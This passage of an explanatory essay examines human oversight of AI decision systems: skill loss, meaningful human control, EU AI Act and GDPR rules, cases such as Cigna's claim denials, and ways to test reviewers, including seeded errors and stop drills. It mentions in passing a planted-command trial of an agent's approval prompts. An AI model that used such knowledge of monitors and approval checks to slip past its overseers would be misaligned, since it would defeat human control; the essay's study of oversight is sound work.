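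His plan also measures separately how much an AI helps a reviewer and how much skill she loses while using it, which are easy to confuse. Suppose she caught 60 percent of errors before getting the AI and catches 80 percent with it. If she catches 60 percent when it is switched off a year later, the 20-point drop shows how much the AI helps, and her own skill hasn't declined. If she catches 45 percent, she has probably lost skill. But even if she still catches 60 percent, the AI may have kept her from improving, because another year of practice without it could have raised her to 70. To find out, the organization would have to compare her with similar colleagues who kept working without AI.

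These questions cannot be answered from results produced with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterwards without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes a similar point about 10,419 competitive programmers. Two programmers with very different skills can submit equally good work when they use AI, and contests without AI can help show the difference.

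### Skills that people can let go

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Someone who cannot multiply 412 by 38 on paper can use a calculator, and can still notice a typing mistake by estimating that the answer should be near 400 × 40 = 16,000. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy. If software reliably finds polyps, doctors may focus less on searching each image and more on exposing the whole lining of the intestine and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is missing or wrong.

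For a skill to be safe to give up, several things would have to be true:

- **The machine is reliable on the cases it actually gets,** including rare ones, and stays reliable after updates.
- **Another check can catch its errors without the lost skill.** A computer refuses to run a program with a misspelled command, so programmers can afford to forget spellings. It will happily run a program that calculates the wrong average.
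- **The work can wait, or someone else can do it, when the machine is unavailable.**
- **Nobody needs the skill in order to learn another one.** A beginner who never fixes their own errors may not learn to recognize an agent's.

The benefit while the software is on also has to outweigh the loss while it is off. Suppose software helps doctors find adenomas in 3 more patients per 100, but lost practice makes them miss adenomas in 6 more per 100 when they work without it. Patients as a whole benefit only if the software is on for more than two-thirds of examinations. At two-thirds, the average gain of 2 per 100 (3 × ⅔) equals the average loss (6 × ⅓).

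The Polish centers' figures do not show such a benefit. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on days with the software, compared with 22.4 percent on days without it and 28.4 percent before it arrived. The patients differed between the periods, and after adjustment the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could be due to chance. But a hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would conclude that the software was helping and miss the fall in unaided detection. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal such a fall if the hospital had also recorded its doctors' detection rate before the software arrived.

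## Judging whether a person has meaningful control

People have *meaningful human control* over an AI system when they have the information, ability, time and authority to change the outcome. A reviewer with the skills to catch the system's mistakes may still lack this control because she gets two seconds per case, sees only a score, or isn't allowed to overrule the system. Organizations often claim meaningful control because a person approves each decision. Anyone judging that claim has to find out what the person can actually do.

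### Tracking, tracing and real authority

The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments argued over how much say a person should have in each attack. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more general meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
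- **Tracing:** For any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a bank wants to refuse loans only to people who probably cannot repay them. If its software also refuses people because they recently moved house, and moving has nothing to do with repayment, the system fails the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition if the employee who signs the refusals doesn't know how the software works, her managers assume she is checking it, and the developers don't know how the bank uses it.

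Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An airbag can meet both, since it inflates for the reasons its engineers had in mind and they can answer for how it works. The bank employee approves every refusal, but her bank may still meet neither condition. The conditions are harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons are relevant, and they do not include a test for whether a system meets them.

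Economists have a simpler distinction that is easier to measure. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority can reject any proposal from a subordinate. But if she knows too little to judge a proposal and trusts that the subordinate wants roughly what she wants, her best choice is to accept it, which gives the subordinate real authority.

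Suppose the manager learns enough to make her own choice in 20 percent of cases, and the subordinate has a proposal ready in 90 percent. In practice, the manager decides 20 percent of cases and the subordinate decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent. If the manager's workload grows until she can study only 5 percent of cases, the subordinate's share rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 percent, even though the rules haven't changed. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates more real authority. Both are common when one person supervises fast AI agents.

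In their model, a manager can reasonably accept a subordinate's proposals unread because she has grounds to think that the subordinate's interests are close to her own. A person who approves an AI's proposals needs similar grounds, such as a record of how often the AI was right on this kind of case.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as education, hiring and credit, and AI in some regulated products. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, which for a bank's loan reviewer might look like this:

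| Ability under Article 14 | What it could mean for the reviewer | How it could fail in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it does badly on self-employed applicants and can see when it starts refusing more of them | She sees one application at a time, so she never notices a pattern |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept recommendations, and that she may too | The bank shows a warning that everyone clicks away |
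| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 72 means a 72 percent chance of repayment or a rank among applicants | The screen shows the score without a scale |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant a loan that the system would refuse | An override needs a manager's signature, while accepting the refusal doesn't |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can suspend automatic refusals without losing the applications in progress | Only the software's vendor can suspend it |

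When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The article requires providers to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate" but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the law contains little detail about technical design and leaves the choice of suitable measures mainly to the provider. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

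The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A bank's loan reviewer can understand automation bias and still accept nearly all of the system's recommendations because she has 300 applications to finish by five.

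These duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026.

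Many agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the law but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that books business trips would probably not be high-risk. They also argue that the law's approach to oversight does not suit systems built to work largely without people.

### The GDPR rule on automated decisions

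Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

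The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organization could try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. But a decision still counts as solely automated if the employee routinely passes it on without influencing it. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant information.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. The agency gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

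The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer a loan. The CJEU ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's final decision counted, the agency could avoid the rule, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan but little real authority.

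The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. But a separate company produced the score in that case, and the court did not decide how closely an organization's own employees must review its software's output.

Article 22 itself may change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the European Commission had proposed changing the article's structure, but that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its position on the wider reform in October 2026 and was about to start negotiating the final text.

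### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that a person be able to override the software, and some require the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

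He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. In the experiments he reviews, people often failed to recognize bad advice, overrode good advice, and introduced biases of their own. He concludes that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong, while the managers who bought the system and the company that built it escape responsibility.

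Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. He also wants the public to be able to review the justification and then approve or reject it. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the people who oversee algorithms.

One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. At the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz proposed that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to information about the situation, and intentions that fit the role. The experiments on approval prompts are consistent with this. Yan's participants knew they were supervising an agent and saw plain-language prompts, and they refused far more often than the testers in Anthropic's planted-command trial.

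Another reply is that oversight was meant to be only one of several safeguards. Under Article 14, it addresses risks that remain after a system has met the law's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes designing oversight to allow for this, for example through collective decisions and limited terms.

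The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, agrees with part of Green's criticism. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that oversight cannot replace sound design. If a system often needs people to step in to prevent harm, the institution should deal with the risks before using it.

These replies answer Green's first step better than his second. Even if oversight could work under good conditions, that doesn't help someone refused a loan by a bank that never checked whether its reviewers had those conditions. Testing the reviewers would also meet one of Green's demands.

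### A test with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether people correct an AI that discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated.

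The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre behind the study, reports that people were just as likely to follow the unfair AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, because participants' own biases still affected their choices.

The result supports Green's first step, at least for this task. It also suggests that the bank's choice of software would affect applicants more than having a reviewer would. One possible explanation is that people cannot see discrimination in a single case. If an AI prefers the man in 60 of 100 pairs of equally qualified candidates, each recommendation may look defensible, and only someone who sees all 100 can detect the bias. An organization can have an auditor with access to all the decisions check for bias, instead of expecting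 each reviewer to detect it.

The researchers also held interviews and workshops. Interview participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed a need for guidance on when to override the AI. They had the power to reject a recommendation, but lacked some of the information and the intentions that Langer and Sterz consider necessary. Because the experiment's decisions affected no real applicants, professionals might take more care at work, though they might take less if they are in a hurry.

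### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The design of a workflow can favor accepting a tool's recommendations even when people are formally free to refuse them. The UK Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on and what they should do next. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported on documents about the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests.

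The documents indicated that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. Privacy International argued that this encouraged them to approve recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office responded that the tool follows fixed rules to help prioritise work, and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and remains responsible for the decision.

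Asking officials to explain why they reject recommendations helps an organization find out what its software gets wrong. But if an official has 50 cases to finish and each explanation takes three minutes, rejecting ten recommendations adds half an hour of work. The extra time is most likely to lead the official to accept a recommendation when the case is doubtful.

A designer could remove the imbalance by asking officials for a one-sentence reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation, or by requiring an explanation for a random tenth of acceptances. The Home Office could also have measured the effect by having some officials explain acceptances instead of rejections for a month. If those officials accepted far fewer recommendations, the form was influencing decisions. The documents alone do not show whether officials accepted recommendations they would otherwise have refused.

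### Cigna's claim reviews

At Cigna, an American health insurer, the problem was pace. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx that compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. If the two did not match, the software passed the claim to a Cigna doctor to deny.

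Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total (300,000 × 1.2 ÷ 3,600). Two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could sign off on 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, relatively cheap procedures and uses simple code matching rather than AI. It also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from getting care. Patients could still receive a bill they had expected their insurance to pay, and they could appeal.

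Cigna could not cite the doctors' signatures as evidence that a doctor had checked each claim, because the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. That was too little time to discover from a patient's file that the rule was wrong, so the signatures added no medical judgment. The denials may still have been correct, but if the rule was always right, the signatures were unnecessary.

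### Measuring both kinds of reliance

A test of control has to cover both overreliance and underreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers combine the two into a single sum or ratio, which can hide the fact that a reviewer accepts good advice but fails to reject bad advice.

Max Schemmer and colleagues keep them apart in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They compare people's answers before and after the advice, using only the cases in which it could make a difference:

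- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all those in which their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all those in which their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Both would be 100 percent for someone who always knew whom to believe. Suppose a loan reviewer decides 100 past applications whose outcomes the bank already knows:

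| Her first answer | The AI's advice | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 percent, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 percent. Her accuracy rose from 72 percent to 81 percent, even though she gave up six of the ten right answers that the AI disputed. If she had copied the AI every time, she would have scored 82 percent with a relative self-reliance of zero.

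The second measure covers only ten cases, so a real test needs many more. Asking for a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, so people may do better in the test than at work. The method also requires cases with a right answer. For other choices, an organization can vary the AI's preference at random and measure how far people follow it, as in Anthropic's study of judgment calls.

### Seeded errors

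An organization can also plant errors among the real cases, as suggested earlier for Utah's prescription pilot. Airport software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues' method, planting errors does not interrupt people's normal work.

Errors planted to test a reviewer must resemble the ones the AI makes, including omissions. A loan file that leaves out a debt is a better test than one that lists the applicant's age as 400. If the reviewer approves a planted case, the software must stop it from taking effect. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they don't harm reviewers' performance or affect outsiders, and advises recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond.

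Seeding too many errors distorts the result, because people tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are common. A reviewer who sees an error in one of every five files will probably catch a larger share than a reviewer who sees an error in one of every hundred. Telling staff that the organization runs these tests, but not when, is fairer than keeping the tests secret and may help staff stay alert.

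Suppose a reviewer catches 13 of 20 seeded errors, or 65 percent. With so few errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 82 percent, so her true rate could be below half or as high as four in five. If she caught 65 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 55 to 74 percent. An organization can reach 100 by seeding a few errors each week and combining the results, but it will then be slower to notice changes in a reviewer's performance.

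The catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, which here is the share of correct cases that the reviewer rejects. *Signal detection theory*, a method from the study of perception, uses both rates to measure separately how well a person can tell correct cases from incorrect ones and how readily they reject a case.

The method assumes that each case raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, and that she rejects the case if her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong cases raise more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, each following a bell curve with the same spread. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the catch rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard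 bell curve, then:

Sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Criterion = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] ÷ 2

Suppose the reviewer who caught 65 percent of the errors also rejected 10 percent of the correct cases. Since *z*(0.65) is about 0.39 and *z*(0.10) about −1.28, her sensitivity is 0.39 + 1.28 = 1.67, and her criterion is −(0.39 − 1.28) ÷ 2, or about 0.45. A sensitivity of zero would mean that she was guessing. A criterion above zero means that she leans toward approval. Comparing her with two colleagues shows why both numbers are useful:

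| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct cases rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65 percent | 10 percent | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 85 percent | 26 percent | 1.68 | −0.20 |
| Carla | 65 percent | 40 percent | 0.64 | −0.07 |

Ben catches more errors than Ana, but only because he rejects more of everything. With a neutral threshold, each would catch about 80 percent of errors and reject about 20 percent of correct cases. Carla catches as many errors as Ana but is much worse at telling errors from correct cases. She needs training or better information, while asking Ana to be stricter might be enough.

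Leaning toward approval can be reasonable when errors are rare. If 40 of every 1,000 cases are wrong, there are 24 correct cases for each wrong one, so a neutral threshold is best only if a missed error does 24 times as much harm as a needless rejection. If the two mistakes do about equal harm, Ana should lean even further toward approval.

### The quality of overrides

Organizations often count how many of the AI's outputs people override, because the number is easy to collect. The EDPS suggests override frequency as one measure of oversight, along with the error detection rate. But a low override rate may only mean that the AI is usually right.

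Suppose Ana reviews 1,000 loan decisions, of which 40 are wrong. She overrides 26 of the wrong decisions and 96 of the 960 correct ones, 122 in total. A colleague who overrode 122 decisions at random would have the same override rate but catch only about five errors.

Only 26 of Ana's 122 overrides, or 21 percent, are justified. If her rejections were final, the bank would make 110 wrong decisions (96 needless rejections and 14 missed errors) instead of 40 without her. Her review would still reduce total harm if a missed error were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection (96 ÷ 26). Alternatively, the bank could send her rejections to a second person, who would have 122 cases to examine instead of 1,000.

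To measure override quality, someone has to find out which decisions were right. The EDPS recommends recording and analyzing every override, and also checking a fixed share of all decisions, such as 10 percent, that includes different outcomes. Studying only the overrides would miss the 14 errors that Ana approved. In hiring or lending, the auditor should also compare overrides across groups of applicants, since reviewers can introduce a bias that the AI did not have.

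### Time per case

Time records can show that a real review was impossible, as they did at Cigna. Suppose a reviewer needs at least six minutes to read a loan file and compare it with the AI's reasons. She can properly check at most 80 files in eight hours. If the bank gives her 240 files that day, she has an average of two minutes for each, and at least two-thirds of them cannot get a full review.

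The bank could hire more reviewers, have its current reviewer examine only the 80 most important files, or admit that software decides the rest. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, and a break after especially serious or upsetting decisions.

A long review time is weaker evidence of careful review than a short one is of careless review. In a study by Khojah and colleagues, programmers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not appear to read it more thoroughly. A file may also stay open while the reviewer is away. Averages can mislead too, because a reviewer might spend 20 minutes on each of a few files and two seconds on each of the others. The organization should look at how review times vary and check whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases and open the documents they need.

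### The ability to stop

The last test is whether a person can stop the system. An organization can find out with a drill like the one suggested earlier for agents, using a harmless fault such as a batch of test applications that the software refuses for no reason. It should record four things:

1. How long it takes someone to notice.
2. How long it then takes to stop the system.
3. How many more decisions or actions the system completes in the meantime.
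4. Whether the work in progress is intact afterwards.

If an agent sends six emails a minute and people need ten minutes to notice a fault and two more to stop the agent, 72 wrong emails will go out. A bigger stop button would shorten only the last two minutes. To prevent most of the damage, the organization would need an alarm, a slower agent or a limit on how many emails the agent can send before someone looks at them.

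A drill can also reveal whether people feel free to stop the system. The EDPS recommends giving them "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without fear of punishment, when they suspect a general problem. A reviewer may know how to stop the system but call her manager first because the last person who stopped it had to explain the lost revenue. The organization should therefore run some drills while the manager is away and look at what happened to people who stopped the system and turned out to be wrong.
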